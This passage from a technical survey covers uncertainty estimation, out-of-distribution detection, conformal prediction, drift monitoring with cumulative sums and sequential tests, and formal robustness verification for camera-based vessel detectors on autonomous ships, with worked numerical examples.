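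Combining detectors also requires deciding which boxes from different networks belong to the same object. *How To Effectively Train An Ensemble Of Faster R-CNN Object Detectors* (2023) compares ways of merging them. It also reduces computation by having all members share the stage that proposes candidate regions, with separate stages only for judging them. However, if the shared stage does not propose a small boat, no member can find it, and the ensemble shows no disagreement. With entirely separate detectors, one of the five might still report the boat.

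### Energy and artificial outliers

Disagreement takes several passes to measure. The energy score needs only one, and it uses the information that softmax discards, the overall level of the logits:

E = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

The logits 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.07, while 10, 7 and 6 give −10.07, although the softmax scores are identical. Low energy usually means that the image resembles the training data, as *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) explains. A developer can then set an energy limit that most familiar images fall below and treat any image above it as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training images.

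Nothing in an ordinary network's training makes it give strange images a high energy, because the training included none. Collecting real examples of everything that might float past a ship is impossible, so virtual outlier synthesis creates artificial ones in the network's internal feature space rather than as images.

For each class, the method takes the feature vectors that the network calculates for the training images and fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with a mean and a covariance. It then draws points from the thin outer parts of each cloud and uses these as outliers. Training now minimises two losses together:

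total loss = classification loss + β × outlier loss

The outlier loss is small when the network separates the energies of real images from those of the artificial outliers, and β sets the weight of this loss.

The artificial outliers lie around the edges of the known classes. If the features of an unfamiliar pilot boat fall in the middle of the "leisure craft" cluster, its energy score will be low, so the method will accept it as a leisure craft.

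### The SHIPS experiments

Becktor and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, tested these methods for GreenHopper, a vessel meant to cross the Limfjord at Aalborg on its own. They had already built a detector for two broad classes, ships and buoys. The new network assigns the image of a single object to one of seven finer classes: red buoys, green buoys, people or kayaks, commercial vessels, leisure craft, sailing boats with the sail down, and sailing boats with the sail up. The difference between the last two matters under Rule 18.

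Their dataset, SHIPS, has about 11,000 training images and 3,000 test images, taken from their own recordings, the Singapore Maritime Dataset, online pictures of the Limfjord and general image collections. The training set includes 3,020 images of commercial vessels and 566 of green buoys. The network was a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier, and it labelled 97.58% of the test images correctly.

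Becktor and colleagues tested outlier detection by showing the trained network images from outside its seven classes. Their main measure is the false-positive rate at 95% true positives. With familiar images as the positive class, this is the share of outliers that pass when the limit is set so that 95% of familiar images pass. Random scores would let 95% of outliers pass. They also report the reverse, the share of familiar images flagged when the limit is set to flag 95% of outliers.

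| Method, on SHIPS | Correct labels | Outliers accepted | Familiar images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Wide ResNet | 97.58% | 54.66% | 48.62% |
| Outlier synthesis | 97.58% | 32.26% | 44.17% |
| Outlier synthesis, ten dropout passes | 97.32% | 30.64% | 39.41% |
| Logit normalisation | 96.88% | 87.41% | 66.40% |
| Logit normalisation, outlier synthesis, ten dropout passes | 96.68% | 76.27% | 62.50% |

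Outlier synthesis accounts for most of the improvement. Ten dropout passes lowered the share of accepted outliers by another 1.6 points, but took about ten times the computation. The paper doesn't report how much results on SHIPS vary between repeated runs, so it is hard to judge such a small difference. (The paper's stated gain of 44.2% is relative to the plain network; the figures in its table give 43.9%.) Even the best version accepts nearly a third of the outliers. If it were made strict enough to catch 95% of them, it would also flag 39% of the familiar ships and buoys.

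Logit normalisation divides the logits by their length during training, so the network cannot lower its loss just by making them all larger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, it cut the share of accepted outliers from 51.70% to 14.82%, and adding outlier synthesis and dropout cut it further to 11.91%. On SHIPS, logit normalisation gave far worse results than training without it. Becktor and colleagues suggest that the small size and uneven mix of their dataset may explain this.

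A developer could easily have missed this failure, because accuracy on SHIPS fell by less than one point with logit normalisation, and Becktor and colleagues report that the network remained well calibrated. Neither accuracy nor calibration on familiar images therefore shows whether a network can recognise unfamiliar ones.

The outliers are the weakest part of the test. They came from six image sets that researchers commonly use with CIFAR-10: close-ups of textures, photographs of house numbers, and four sets of general scenes (Places365, iSUN, and cropped and resized versions of LSUN). Becktor and colleagues describe none of them as maritime, although Places365 is broad and may include some coastline. Telling a ferry from a house number is much easier than telling a known type of workboat from an unknown one.

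The results also depend heavily on the choice of outliers. On CIFAR-10, the best method accepted 0.13% of the cropped LSUN images but 24% of the textures and 32% of Places365. The paper gives only averages for SHIPS. A fair test for a ship would use things that float, such as drifting containers, fishing floats, seals, and vessel types deliberately left out of the training set.

Mutual information did better at picking out wrong labels. With outlier synthesis and ten dropout passes, it was about seven times as high for misclassified SHIPS images as for correctly classified ones, and 4.5 times as high for outliers as for familiar images. A developer cannot use these group ratios to work out how many errors a given mutual-information threshold would catch.

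### Work since 2023

Two later methods, *ARES* (2025) and *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, refine how artificial outliers are generated from the training data. Both are general methods rather than maritime ones.

*Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) presents a method for detecting unusual vessel motion instead of unusual images. One network predicts the vessel's next 60 states, at one-second steps, from the previous 60. A second network, trained to reproduce normal states, flags predictions that it reproduces badly. In simulations with five vessel models, including underwater vehicles, the method separated normal from disturbed motion with scores of up to 99%. The disturbances were sensor noise, shifted rudder angles and sudden currents. Such a system could warn of a steering fault, but it would not react to a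 boat that the camera has failed to recognise.

Kuhn and colleagues used a network, supplied by someone else, that marks icebergs in satellite images. They could not look inside it or retrain it, a problem many shipowners will share. They therefore trained a second network on the same kind of image and the first network's output to predict how wrong that output would be at each point. They treat a high predicted error as uncertainty.

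On 481 images from the Sentinel satellites, this second network flagged only 23.0% of the errors as uncertain, compared with 24.8% for Monte Carlo dropout and 16.3% for predictive entropy. These are averages over all possible limits, including some so lenient that almost nothing counts as uncertain. A well-chosen limit could catch more errors but would also give more false warnings. Kuhn and colleagues call the iceberg data small and imbalanced. On a larger set of drone images, the second network flagged 55% of the errors, about twice as many as either alternative.

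The main difficulty in the iceberg images was telling ice from cloud, which a camera on a ship's mast rarely has to do, so the percentages do not carry over to ships. The approach might, since it needs only images, outputs and labels. But like any trained network, the second one is limited by its training images. It learns where the first network fails on those images, and has no examples of how the first will fail in conditions nobody has recorded.

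### Conformal prediction

Unlike the methods so far, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. It works with any detector because it uses only the errors the detector made on a set of labelled images. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains it for autonomous systems in general.

A developer first chooses an error to bound, such as the number of pixels between the bottom of a box and the true waterline. The developer then measures that error on 99 labelled objects not used in training and sorts the results. The 90th smallest error is a 90% bound on the error for the next object.

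The reasoning is short. Taken together, the 99 old errors and the new one make 100 values. If the new object comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors is 90 in 100. In general, with K errors and an allowed failure rate δ, the bound is the error with rank

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

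If the 90th smallest error is 2 pixels, there is at least a 90% probability that a waterline detected 10 pixels below the horizon is actually between 8 and 12 pixels below it. In the range example, this puts the ship between 1,670 and 2,500 m away. A worse detector would get a wider interval with the same guarantee.

Conformal intervals can come much closer to their target coverage than uncalibrated ones. Taylor and colleagues summarise a comparison by Timans and colleagues on everyday photographs, in which intervals were meant to contain the true box 90% of the time. Conformal intervals did so 88% of the time, and intervals from an uncalibrated ensemble did so 21% of the time.

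The same procedure can produce a set of classes instead of a single label. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines such sets with intervals for the corners of the box. If a set contains both "sailing vessel" and "power-driven vessel", the collision avoidance system cannot yet apply Rule 18. The method can also calibrate each class separately if every class has enough examples. Because the rank p must not exceed K, a 90% bound needs at least 9 errors, a 99% bound needs 99 and a 99.9% bound needs 999.

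The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. With one particular set of 99 errors, the true coverage is typically within about 3 points of 90%. The 90% is also an average over conditions. If a tenth of the images are foggy, a bound that holds for 95% of clear images and only 45% of foggy ones still covers 90% overall.

The calibration errors must also be independent, or at least their order must make no statistical difference. Ninety-nine consecutive frames of the same approaching ferry do not meet this condition, because they share the same light, the same hull and largely the same error. Proper calibration would take each error from a different encounter, so a 99.9% bound would require data from a large number of encounters.

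### When new conditions differ from the calibration data

The argument holds only if the new object comes from the same conditions as the old ones, and under distribution shift it doesn't. How much this can weaken the result depends on the size of the shift, which is often measured by the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

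If the distance is ρ, a guarantee of 1 − δ falls to 1 − δ − ρ at worst. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for an optimisation problem, and the same subtraction applies to detection errors. At a distance of 0.129, a 90% bound could cover as little as 77.1% of new cases.

The value 0.129 comes from an example by Lindemann and colleagues and corresponds to a small change. They simulated an F-16 whose starting altitude averaged 1,000 ft (standard deviation 10 ft) and whose speed averaged 650 ft/s (standard deviation 5 ft/s), then moved the averages to 998 ft and 651 ft/s. The change from clear air to 4 km visibility, which removes 86% of the contrast of a ship 2 km away, would probably produce a far larger distance between sets of images.

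Robust conformal prediction compensates by choosing a larger error as the bound. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas for several measures of distance. For total variation, the developer adds the distance to the target. In the F-16 example, the target is 80%, and adding the distance means the bound has to cover 92.9% of the calibration errors. With 99 errors, the developer takes the 93rd smallest instead of the 80th.

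For a target of 90%, adding the distance of 0.129 gives 102.9%. No error can be larger than 102.9% of the errors in the calibration set, so the method cannot give a finite bound. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) also requires the corrected level to stay below 1. At a distance of 0.129, no amount of calibration data can guarantee more than 87.1% coverage.

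These are worst cases, and a real shift may do less harm. In the F-16 example, one uncorrected method fell below its 80% target after the shift, while a more cautious uncorrected method stayed above it. But a guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and it requires a defensible limit on ρ. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the distance impractical when the two distributions are unknown. Lindemann and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples or choosing it as a safety margin.

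For a detector, the relevant distance is between the old and new errors, which is never larger than the distance between the old and new images. This is of limited help, because measuring a shift in the errors requires labelled images from the new conditions, and a developer with enough of those would find it simpler to recalibrate.

Adaptive conformal prediction avoids estimating the distance by correcting the bound as it goes. After each new case it checks whether the error stayed within the bound, and it updates the working failure rate:

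δ_next = δ_now + γ(δ − e)

Here e is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the size of the step. With a target δ of 0.1, each failure lowers the working rate by 0.9γ, which widens the bound, and each success raises it by 0.1γ. These changes cancel out when there is one failure in ten. The method makes no assumption about how conditions change, but it guarantees only the long-run average, so the bound could still fail repeatedly during an hour of fog.

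It also needs the true answer soon after each prediction. On a ship, AIS and radar could supply this for a ferry, but not for a dinghy that appears only in the camera image, so predictions about the dinghy would never be used to correct the bound.

### Missed objects

All these estimates start from a detection. If the detector misses a boat, there is no softmax score to rescale, no set of boxes to compare and no interval to widen. The collision avoidance system receives the same output as it would for empty water. A score for the whole image might still show that something is unusual, but not that there is a boat or where it is. Tracking such scores over time is one way to look for gradual shift.

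Some missed objects were candidates inside the detector, but the software discarded them, along with hundreds of wave crests, because their scores fell below the confidence threshold. Conformal methods can account for these misses if they calibrate the threshold itself. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) do this first in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, then calculate margins for the boxes and sets of classes. Methods that start from boxes above a fixed threshold generally give a guarantee only for the objects found.

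To calibrate the threshold, a developer measures the average share of objects missed per image, R, at each setting on n labelled images. The chosen threshold is the highest one for which

(n·R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the share of misses that the developer will accept. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the next image. With 99 images and α = 20%, the average share missed in the calibration images must not exceed 19.2%.

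In ongoing work, Taylor and colleagues applied this to road images, using the detector YOLOv8x without retraining it. On DAWN, a set of traffic scenes in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog with a single threshold for all weather, more than the accepted 20%. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

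Darkness was much harder to handle. On BDD100K, a larger set of driving images, a detector using a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Recalibrating for night brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the weather, and the camera-based estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions.

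They propose letting the user choose how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. If that number is λ, the system keeps every box whose probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, it keeps every box with a probability of at least 10%. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, so the problem of the harbour and the open sea applies here too. The guarantee on misses meant to accompany the rule is still only planned.

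If the network produces no box matching an object, neither lowering the threshold nor raising λ can recover that object. In their tests, Taylor and colleagues mark the targets that these missing boxes make impossible to meet at any threshold.

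## Can a slow change be noticed in time?

Software can look for gradual shift by giving each image a monitoring score, which measures how unusual the image is for the detector, and tracking that score over time. Either the energy score or the disagreement between dropout passes can be used. The detector's confidence is less suitable because it may hardly change while errors rise sharply. In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) rotated handwritten digits in steps of five degrees until they lay on their sides. The network's performance fell by more than 90%, but its confidence fell by only 14%. Disagreement between 20 dropout passes rose with the errors (rank correlation 0.93).

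The simplest monitor raises an alarm when a single image's score exceeds a limit. Suppose scores were normally distributed during sea trials and the limit was set three standard deviations above the mean. Spray on the lens may push the score far past the limit at once, but salt that builds up over days may raise the mean by only half a standard deviation. The share of images over the limit would then rise only from 0.13% to 0.62%, and each alarm would look the same as one raised by chance.

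### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps the evidence from earlier images. Let z be the latest score, measured in standard deviations above the trial mean. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the rule for updating the sum C:

C_new = max(0, C_old + z − k)

The rule subtracts a small allowance, k, each time so that ordinary scores pull the sum C back towards zero. The software raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation and k is 0.25, the sum grows by an average of 0.25 per sample and reaches a limit of 5 after about 20 samples. A closer approximation, which allows for random variation, gives 17.

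The allowance of half the shift comes from a more general sum, which *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses for cars. For each new error in predicting another vehicle's path, it adds the logarithm of how probable the error would be after a change divided by how probable it would be before. For a normal score whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, that logarithm is δ·(z − δ/2), which subtracts half the shift from each score. According to Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*, no other allowance detects a shift of that size sooner at the same rate of false alarms.

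The false-alarm rate depends on the limit. The table compares monitors that react only to a rising score and uses the same approximation for the cumulative sums.

| Monitor | Average gap between false alarms | Average delay after a half-sigma rise |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image limit of three sigma | 740 samples | 160 samples |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.25, h = 5 | 140 samples | 17 samples |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.25, h = 8 | 740 samples | 29 samples |
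| Cumulative sum, k = 0.25, h = 17.4 | 86,400 samples | 66 samples |

With a limit of 5, much of the cumulative sum's speed comes at the expense of a higher rate of false alarms. With a limit of 8, it gives false alarms as rarely as the single-image limit does and still detects the rise more than five times sooner. Increasing the limit from 8 to 17.4 makes false alarms over 100 times rarer but only a little more than doubles the delay.

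These figures assume that the mean rises suddenly and then stays constant. If it instead climbs by a hundredth of a standard deviation per sample, the sum with a limit of 8 raises an alarm after about 60 samples. By then, there is about a one in five chance that the single-image limit has raised an alarm. Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, provides software that calculates the delay for a drifting mean as well as for a jump.

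Much of this work comes from factory quality control, but other fields use it too. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring for medical AI, rates cumulative sums as effective for detecting subtle, gradual changes and describes a study that applied them to radiology images.

### Video frames are not independent samples

The table assumes that samples are independent, but successive video frames are not. If a sunlit cloud raises the score by one standard deviation for 20 seconds, a sum updated once a second counts the same cloud in every frame, gaining 0.75 each time and passing a limit of 8 after 11 frames.

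One remedy is to use fewer frames. If the correlation between scores one second apart is 0.9 and weakens by the same factor every second, it falls to 0.04 after 30 seconds, so frames that far apart are close to independent. With one frame every 30 seconds and a limit of 8, the monitor detects the half-sigma rise in about 14 minutes and raises a false alarm about every six hours. With the limit of 17.4, detection takes 33 minutes and false alarms are a month apart.

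Averaging wastes less data. Under the same assumption, the mean of 60 successive scores varies about half as much as a single score, so the half-sigma rise becomes a rise of about one sigma in the minute-by-minute averages. According to the software vendor SigmaXL, a monitor that reacts to both rises and falls, with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, needs 10.4 samples to detect a shift of this size and raises a false alarm every 465 samples. At one sample a minute, it would detect the shift in about ten minutes and raise a false alarm about every eight hours.

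Some correlations last much longer than a minute. Scores at dusk are similar from one evening to the next, and haze can last all day. A monitor therefore needs at least separate reference values for day and night, or it will raise an alarm every sunset.

Fourteen minutes is quick compared with salt building up over days, but it can be slow in fog. In the earlier example of thickening fog, visibility drops by 1.4 km in that time. At that rate, visibility would fall from 800 to 500 m, where the simulated tests showed the steepest loss, in only three minutes. The monitor would have to raise its alarm well before that drop, while the detector was still working fairly well.

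### A reference that follows the drift

If a developer keeps updating the trial mean with recent data so that the monitor adapts to new waters and seasons, the updates can hide the drift the monitor is meant to find.

Suppose an ageing camera raises the mean score by 0.02 standard deviations a day. After 150 days the mean is three standard deviations above its trial value, and half of all images exceed the original three-sigma limit. If the software compares each day with the day before, the difference is never more than 0.02, and 0.14% of images exceed the updated limit, against 0.13% with no drift. A cumulative sum with the same daily reference does little better, because the daily difference is far below its allowance. If the sum used the fixed trial value as its reference, it would start raising alarms about once an hour within two weeks.

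*Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (2024) describes a monitor with a similar weakness. It measures how far new recordings lie from the development data. It then keeps a cumulative sum of the relative changes between consecutive measurements, instead of the distances themselves, and ignores changes within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 2%, a distance that grew by 1% at every step would double in 70 steps without adding anything to the sum.

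A fixed reference, by contrast, raises alarms for harmless changes such as low winter sun. A reasonable compromise is to keep the trial reference and add another for winter or a new route only after someone has checked the detector on labelled images from those conditions.

### Comparing groups of images

Averaging a score can miss a change that leaves the mean the same. Two-sample tests use more information. They test whether the features that the network calculates for a window of recent images could come from the same distribution as the features of reference images.

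Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared such tests with single-image scores on aerial photographs. They trained networks to classify scenes from one collection and tested them on scenes from others. On the harder collection, the accuracy of their smallest network fell from 98% to 84%. The Cramér–von Mises test flagged most windows from that collection even when each held only 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance flagged few small windows but improved as the windows grew to 64 images. Single-image scores ranked a shifted image as more unusual than a familiar one in only 71% to 77% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

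The single-image scores took between 0.1 and 4 milliseconds to calculate. Testing a window takes much longer because the images have to arrive first, and Almansour and Tonguz left this wait out of their timings. At one image every 30 seconds, 16 images take eight minutes and 64 take 32 minutes. The shift they tested was also abrupt, with every image in a shifted window coming from another collection. In a gradual shift, each window differs only slightly from the reference, so a test would need more images to detect it. A significant difference also doesn't prove that the detector has become worse, because the arrival of summer yachts changes the features even if the detector finds every yacht.

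Repeating the test also produces more false alarms. At the customary 5% significance level, a test run every eight minutes would give an average of nine false alarms a day with no shift at all. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of use. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) designed one for robots in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*. It trains a small network to tell recent data from older data, which the network can do no better than chance if nothing has changed.

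*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The test keeps a running value that starts at 1. Each correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong guess by 0.54. Under pure guessing, its expected value stays at 1, and by Doob's inequality it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Thirteen correct guesses in a row are enough to reach 100. With noise added to the images, the alarm came after an average of 15 taxiing runs, compared with 38 for an older method. At a new airport, the averages were 22 and 63. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials.

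Each sample is a whole taxiing run, so it doesn't matter that frames within a run resemble each other. A ferry making 15 crossings a day could collect 15 samples in a day, but a container ship might need most of a year to collect that many if each ocean passage counts as one sample.

A slight shift is harder to detect. With these multipliers, the running value tends to grow only if the network guesses correctly more than 62% of the time. At 60% it tends to shrink, and the alarm may never go off. With multipliers closer to 1 (1.2 and 0.8), the value would tend to grow at 60%, but it would take about 230 samples to reach 100.

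Hindy and colleagues ran one test on the images and another on the steering errors that the aircraft's network estimated from them. Noise changed only the images, which suggested a failing sensor. The new airport changed the estimates as well, suggesting that the network needed more training data. These causes would be harder to tell apart on a ship, because salt on the lens hides boats and so changes the detector's output as well as the images.

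### Digital twins watch the ship's motion

A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a real ship and predicts the ship's behaviour. Isaku and colleagues' method flags unusual patterns in the ship's own speed, turn rate, heading and controls, so a dirty camera would trigger it only if the ship began to move strangely as a result.

Isaku and colleagues simulated five vessels, ranging from a 32 kg underwater vehicle to a 175 m container ship. For most vessels, they generated 30 routes, trained the twin on 20 normal ones and disturbed the vessel for two minutes on each of the other ten. They also ran zigzag manoeuvres with the rudder turned much further than normal.

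Results varied widely between vessels and disturbances. With the limit set to catch 95% of abnormal states, detecting noise in the position sensors meant false alarms on 8% to 17% of the cargo ship's normal states, but on at most about 6% for the three smaller vessels. In zigzags that normally used 30° of rudder, the false-alarm rate was 35% for the cargo ship and 32% for the container ship. Isaku and colleagues attribute this to sharp turns that closely resemble the disturbance. A sudden increase in current from 0.5 to 0.65 m/s was easy to detect, with false alarms on fewer than 0.3% of normal states, but they tested this only on the three smaller vessels. A simple comparison of predicted and actual motion detected the increase just as well.

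For everyday use, Isaku and colleagues set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations above the mean error and apply it to one state at a time. This threshold suits the sudden disturbances they tested. But weed growing on a hull would change the ship's handling over months, and detecting that would probably require adding up the errors over time.

### Checking the camera against other sensors

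A presence check compares radar with the camera and raises an alarm when radar is tracking an object but the detector reports nothing at that bearing. A single mismatch may be only an echo from a wave. If the share of unmatched radar tracks rises over several days in similar weather, the camera or detector has probably become worse. A cumulative sum can monitor this share like any other score. The check cannot cover low plastic boats with a weak radar echo.

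Motion can also reveal a wrong class label. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tested this for shore cameras at ports. The check flags a vessel that moves faster than its labelled class normally does, using one limit for speed and another for how fast it closes on a fixed point. For recreational craft, the limits are 21.9 and 10.9 knots. Reifschneider set the limits from a week of AIS tracks off the United States, aiming for each to flag about 5% of ordinary approaches. On tracks held back for testing, the two limits together flagged 4.9% of all ordinary approaches but 12.3% of those by recreational craft.

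To measure detection, Reifschneider replaced the last part of recorded approaches with simulated straight runs at a chosen speed. For vessels labelled recreational, the limit on closing speed flagged 94% of runs at 15 knots and 95% at 20 knots, while the limit on speed flagged about 12% at both. The test used AIS tracks in place of radar and assumed that every track was matched to the right camera detection. NavEYE made the correct match for only 75% of boxes in narrow channels. The limits would also have to change on a moving ship, whose own speed is part of the closing speed.

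The check would catch some of the dangerous labelling errors. A cargo ship with rigid sails, mislabelled as a sailing vessel, would exceed the sailing limit of 7.6 knots if it closed at 14 knots. But the trawler labelled as a cargo ship in the earlier Rule 18 example would pass, because it moves slowly and the check has only upper limits. Reifschneider recommends setting the limits from local traffic and then keeping them fixed in operation, which also prevents the reference from following the drift.

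Research on cars suggests that motion alone gives only a moderate signal of new surroundings. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) trains a network to use the first half of an already observed track to forecast the second half, and scores how strongly the error would change the network's internal values. This score ranked scenes from new cities and weather as more unusual than familiar ones in 71.0% of pairs, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method.

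### Estimating recall from AIS

These monitors show that something has changed, but a shipowner needs to know whether the detector is missing more vessels. AIS can supply some of the labels needed to check this. Software works out where each broadcasting ship should appear in the image, and the share of these ships that the detector finds is an estimate of recall.

Such an estimate needs many ships. Suppose recall was 0.95 in trials and the owner wants to know if it has fallen to 0.90. The test should give a false alarm only 5% of the time and detect a real fall 90% of the time. The standard formula for the number of encounters is

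n = [(1.645·√(0.95·0.05) + 1.282·√(0.90·0.10)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 221

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the values of the normal distribution for 5% and 90%. These must be independent encounters, so all the frames of one passing ship count once. At ten encounters a day the test takes 22 days, and at one a day it takes over seven months.

A cumulative sum can shorten the wait. Each miss adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, and each ship found subtracts ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.05. With a limit of 4, the sum gives a false alarm roughly every 4,000 encounters, which is close to the rate from repeating the fixed test. It detects the fall to 0.90 after about 160 encounters on average. The range at which the detector first finds each ship could be more informative, because it may fall before the detector misses any ship completely.

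The software also has to leave out ships hidden behind land or other vessels, or it will count them as misses. AIS is a weaker check on class labels, because crews enter the ship type by hand, and Reifschneider calls it unreliable in practice.

The greatest weakness of using AIS to measure recall is that many of the small craft most often missed don't carry it. Haze or salt can hide a grey dinghy while a tanker at the same range remains obvious, so recall on AIS ships could stay at 0.95 while recall on dinghies falls sharply. Some small craft carry AIS by choice and can supply labels, but a yacht with a transponder may be larger than a typical boat without one. The owner could measure recall on boats without AIS by sending out a test boat, which would avoid labelling images by hand.

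### Responding to an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the ship can respond safely. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) ask developers to plan the response before deployment, including the immediate action, how to assess the problem's effect and how to correct it. For cars, Vogt and colleagues propose several thresholds for the monitoring score, with responses that escalate from a notification to slowing down to entering a safe state.

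Slowing down gives the ship more time. Suppose two ships approach head-on at 5 m/s each and the detector's range has dropped from 3,000 to 2,000 m. The time from detection to collision falls from 300 to 200 seconds. If own ship halves its speed, the time rises to 267 seconds. But a ship steers less well at low speed. Rule 17 may also require it to hold course and speed once an encounter has begun, so it should slow down before one starts.

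Wider safety margins help when estimated positions are less accurate than usual, but not when the detector misses a boat altogether. In the earlier example of a target placed 300 m too far north, a system with a DCPA limit of 400 m instead of 200 m would have acted.

Calling a person helps with boats the detector misses if that person can see them. A watchkeeper on the bridge can look out of the window, but a remote operator may have only the same camera, with salt on its lens, and needs time to understand the traffic before taking over.

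The ship has to end autonomous operation if conditions no longer fit the operational design domain, which is the waters, weather, traffic and light in which the system is meant to work. Hodge and colleagues note that safety guarantees no longer hold outside this domain. They also point out that training data can leave gaps inside it, so an alarm may be justified even in permitted weather. A car can often pull over, but a ship that stops in a channel becomes an obstacle, so the plan for ending autonomous operation needs a place to wait or anchor, or a crew ready to take control. Cleaning the lens may fix the cause, while retraining the network or recomputing the controller takes longer and needs testing ashore.

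Unnecessary slowdowns delay the ship, and each unnecessary call makes the next one easier to ignore. If a harmful shift occurs once every three months and the monitor gives one false alarm a month, three out of four alarms are false even if it never misses a shift. With five independent monitors, each with the same false-alarm rate, 15 out of 16 would be false. An owner can reduce the disruption by setting lower limits for minor responses than for major ones. A cumulative sum of 8 might start a lens wash, which causes little disruption even four times a day, while the ship slows down or calls for help only at 17.4.

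## What can be proved about the detector?

A monitor can raise an alarm only after conditions have started to change, but formal verification can prove in advance that input changes of a stated kind and size will not alter a network's output. Most verification research concerns networks that assign one label to a small image, a much simpler task than finding ships in a camera image.

### Local robustness

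Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let c(x) be the class that the network assigns to it. The network is locally robust at x within a distance ε if

c(x′) = c(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the distance between two images, usually measured in one of two ways. The maximum norm is the largest change in any pixel value. In an image with 256 grey levels, a limit of 1/255 lets every pixel become one level lighter or darker. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on this norm allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses the Euclidean norm.

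Testing individual altered images cannot establish this property. If each of 100 pixels can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible images, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A verifier analyzes all of them together. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes three possible results: a proof that the class never changes, a counterexample that changes it, or an inconclusive result.

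### Bounding the output layer by layer

To find a proof, the verifier calculates the smallest lead the winning class could have over the other classes. If that lead is above zero, the class cannot change.

For example, suppose an image has just two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and each can change by up to 0.1. The middle layer of the network calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

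and the lead of "ship" over "buoy" is 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5. For the original image, h₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is 0.8, so "ship" leads by 0.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through each layer. Here x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so h₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and h₂ between 0.6 and 1.0. The lowest possible lead then appears to be 2 × 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.5 = −0.1, which is inconclusive.

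But this calculation combines values that cannot occur together. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ to be 0.5, while the highest h₂ requires it to be 0.7. A better method keeps track of how each value depends on the pixels. Both h₁ and h₂ stay positive over the whole range, so the lead equals x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5. Its lowest value is 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.1, which proves that the label stays "ship".

For large networks, the verifier has to approximate these formulas because many neurons can switch between zero and a positive value. If the approximation is too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases, such as one where a neuron is zero and one where it is positive. Each split can double the number of cases, so the verifier may run out of time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool,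 α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with this kind of splitting.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant L limits how much an output can change for a given change in the input. If the highest score leads the next highest by m, and this lead can change by at most L times the distance between two images, then no change to the image smaller than m/L can reduce the lead to zero.

In the two-pixel example, the first layer can lengthen a change by a factor of at most √2 and the last layer by at most √5. The max operation never lengthens it. Multiplying the factors gives L = √10, or 3.16, so the label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of 0.5/3.16 = 0.158. Changing both pixels by 0.1 moves the image by 0.141, so this calculation also proves that such a change cannot alter the label.

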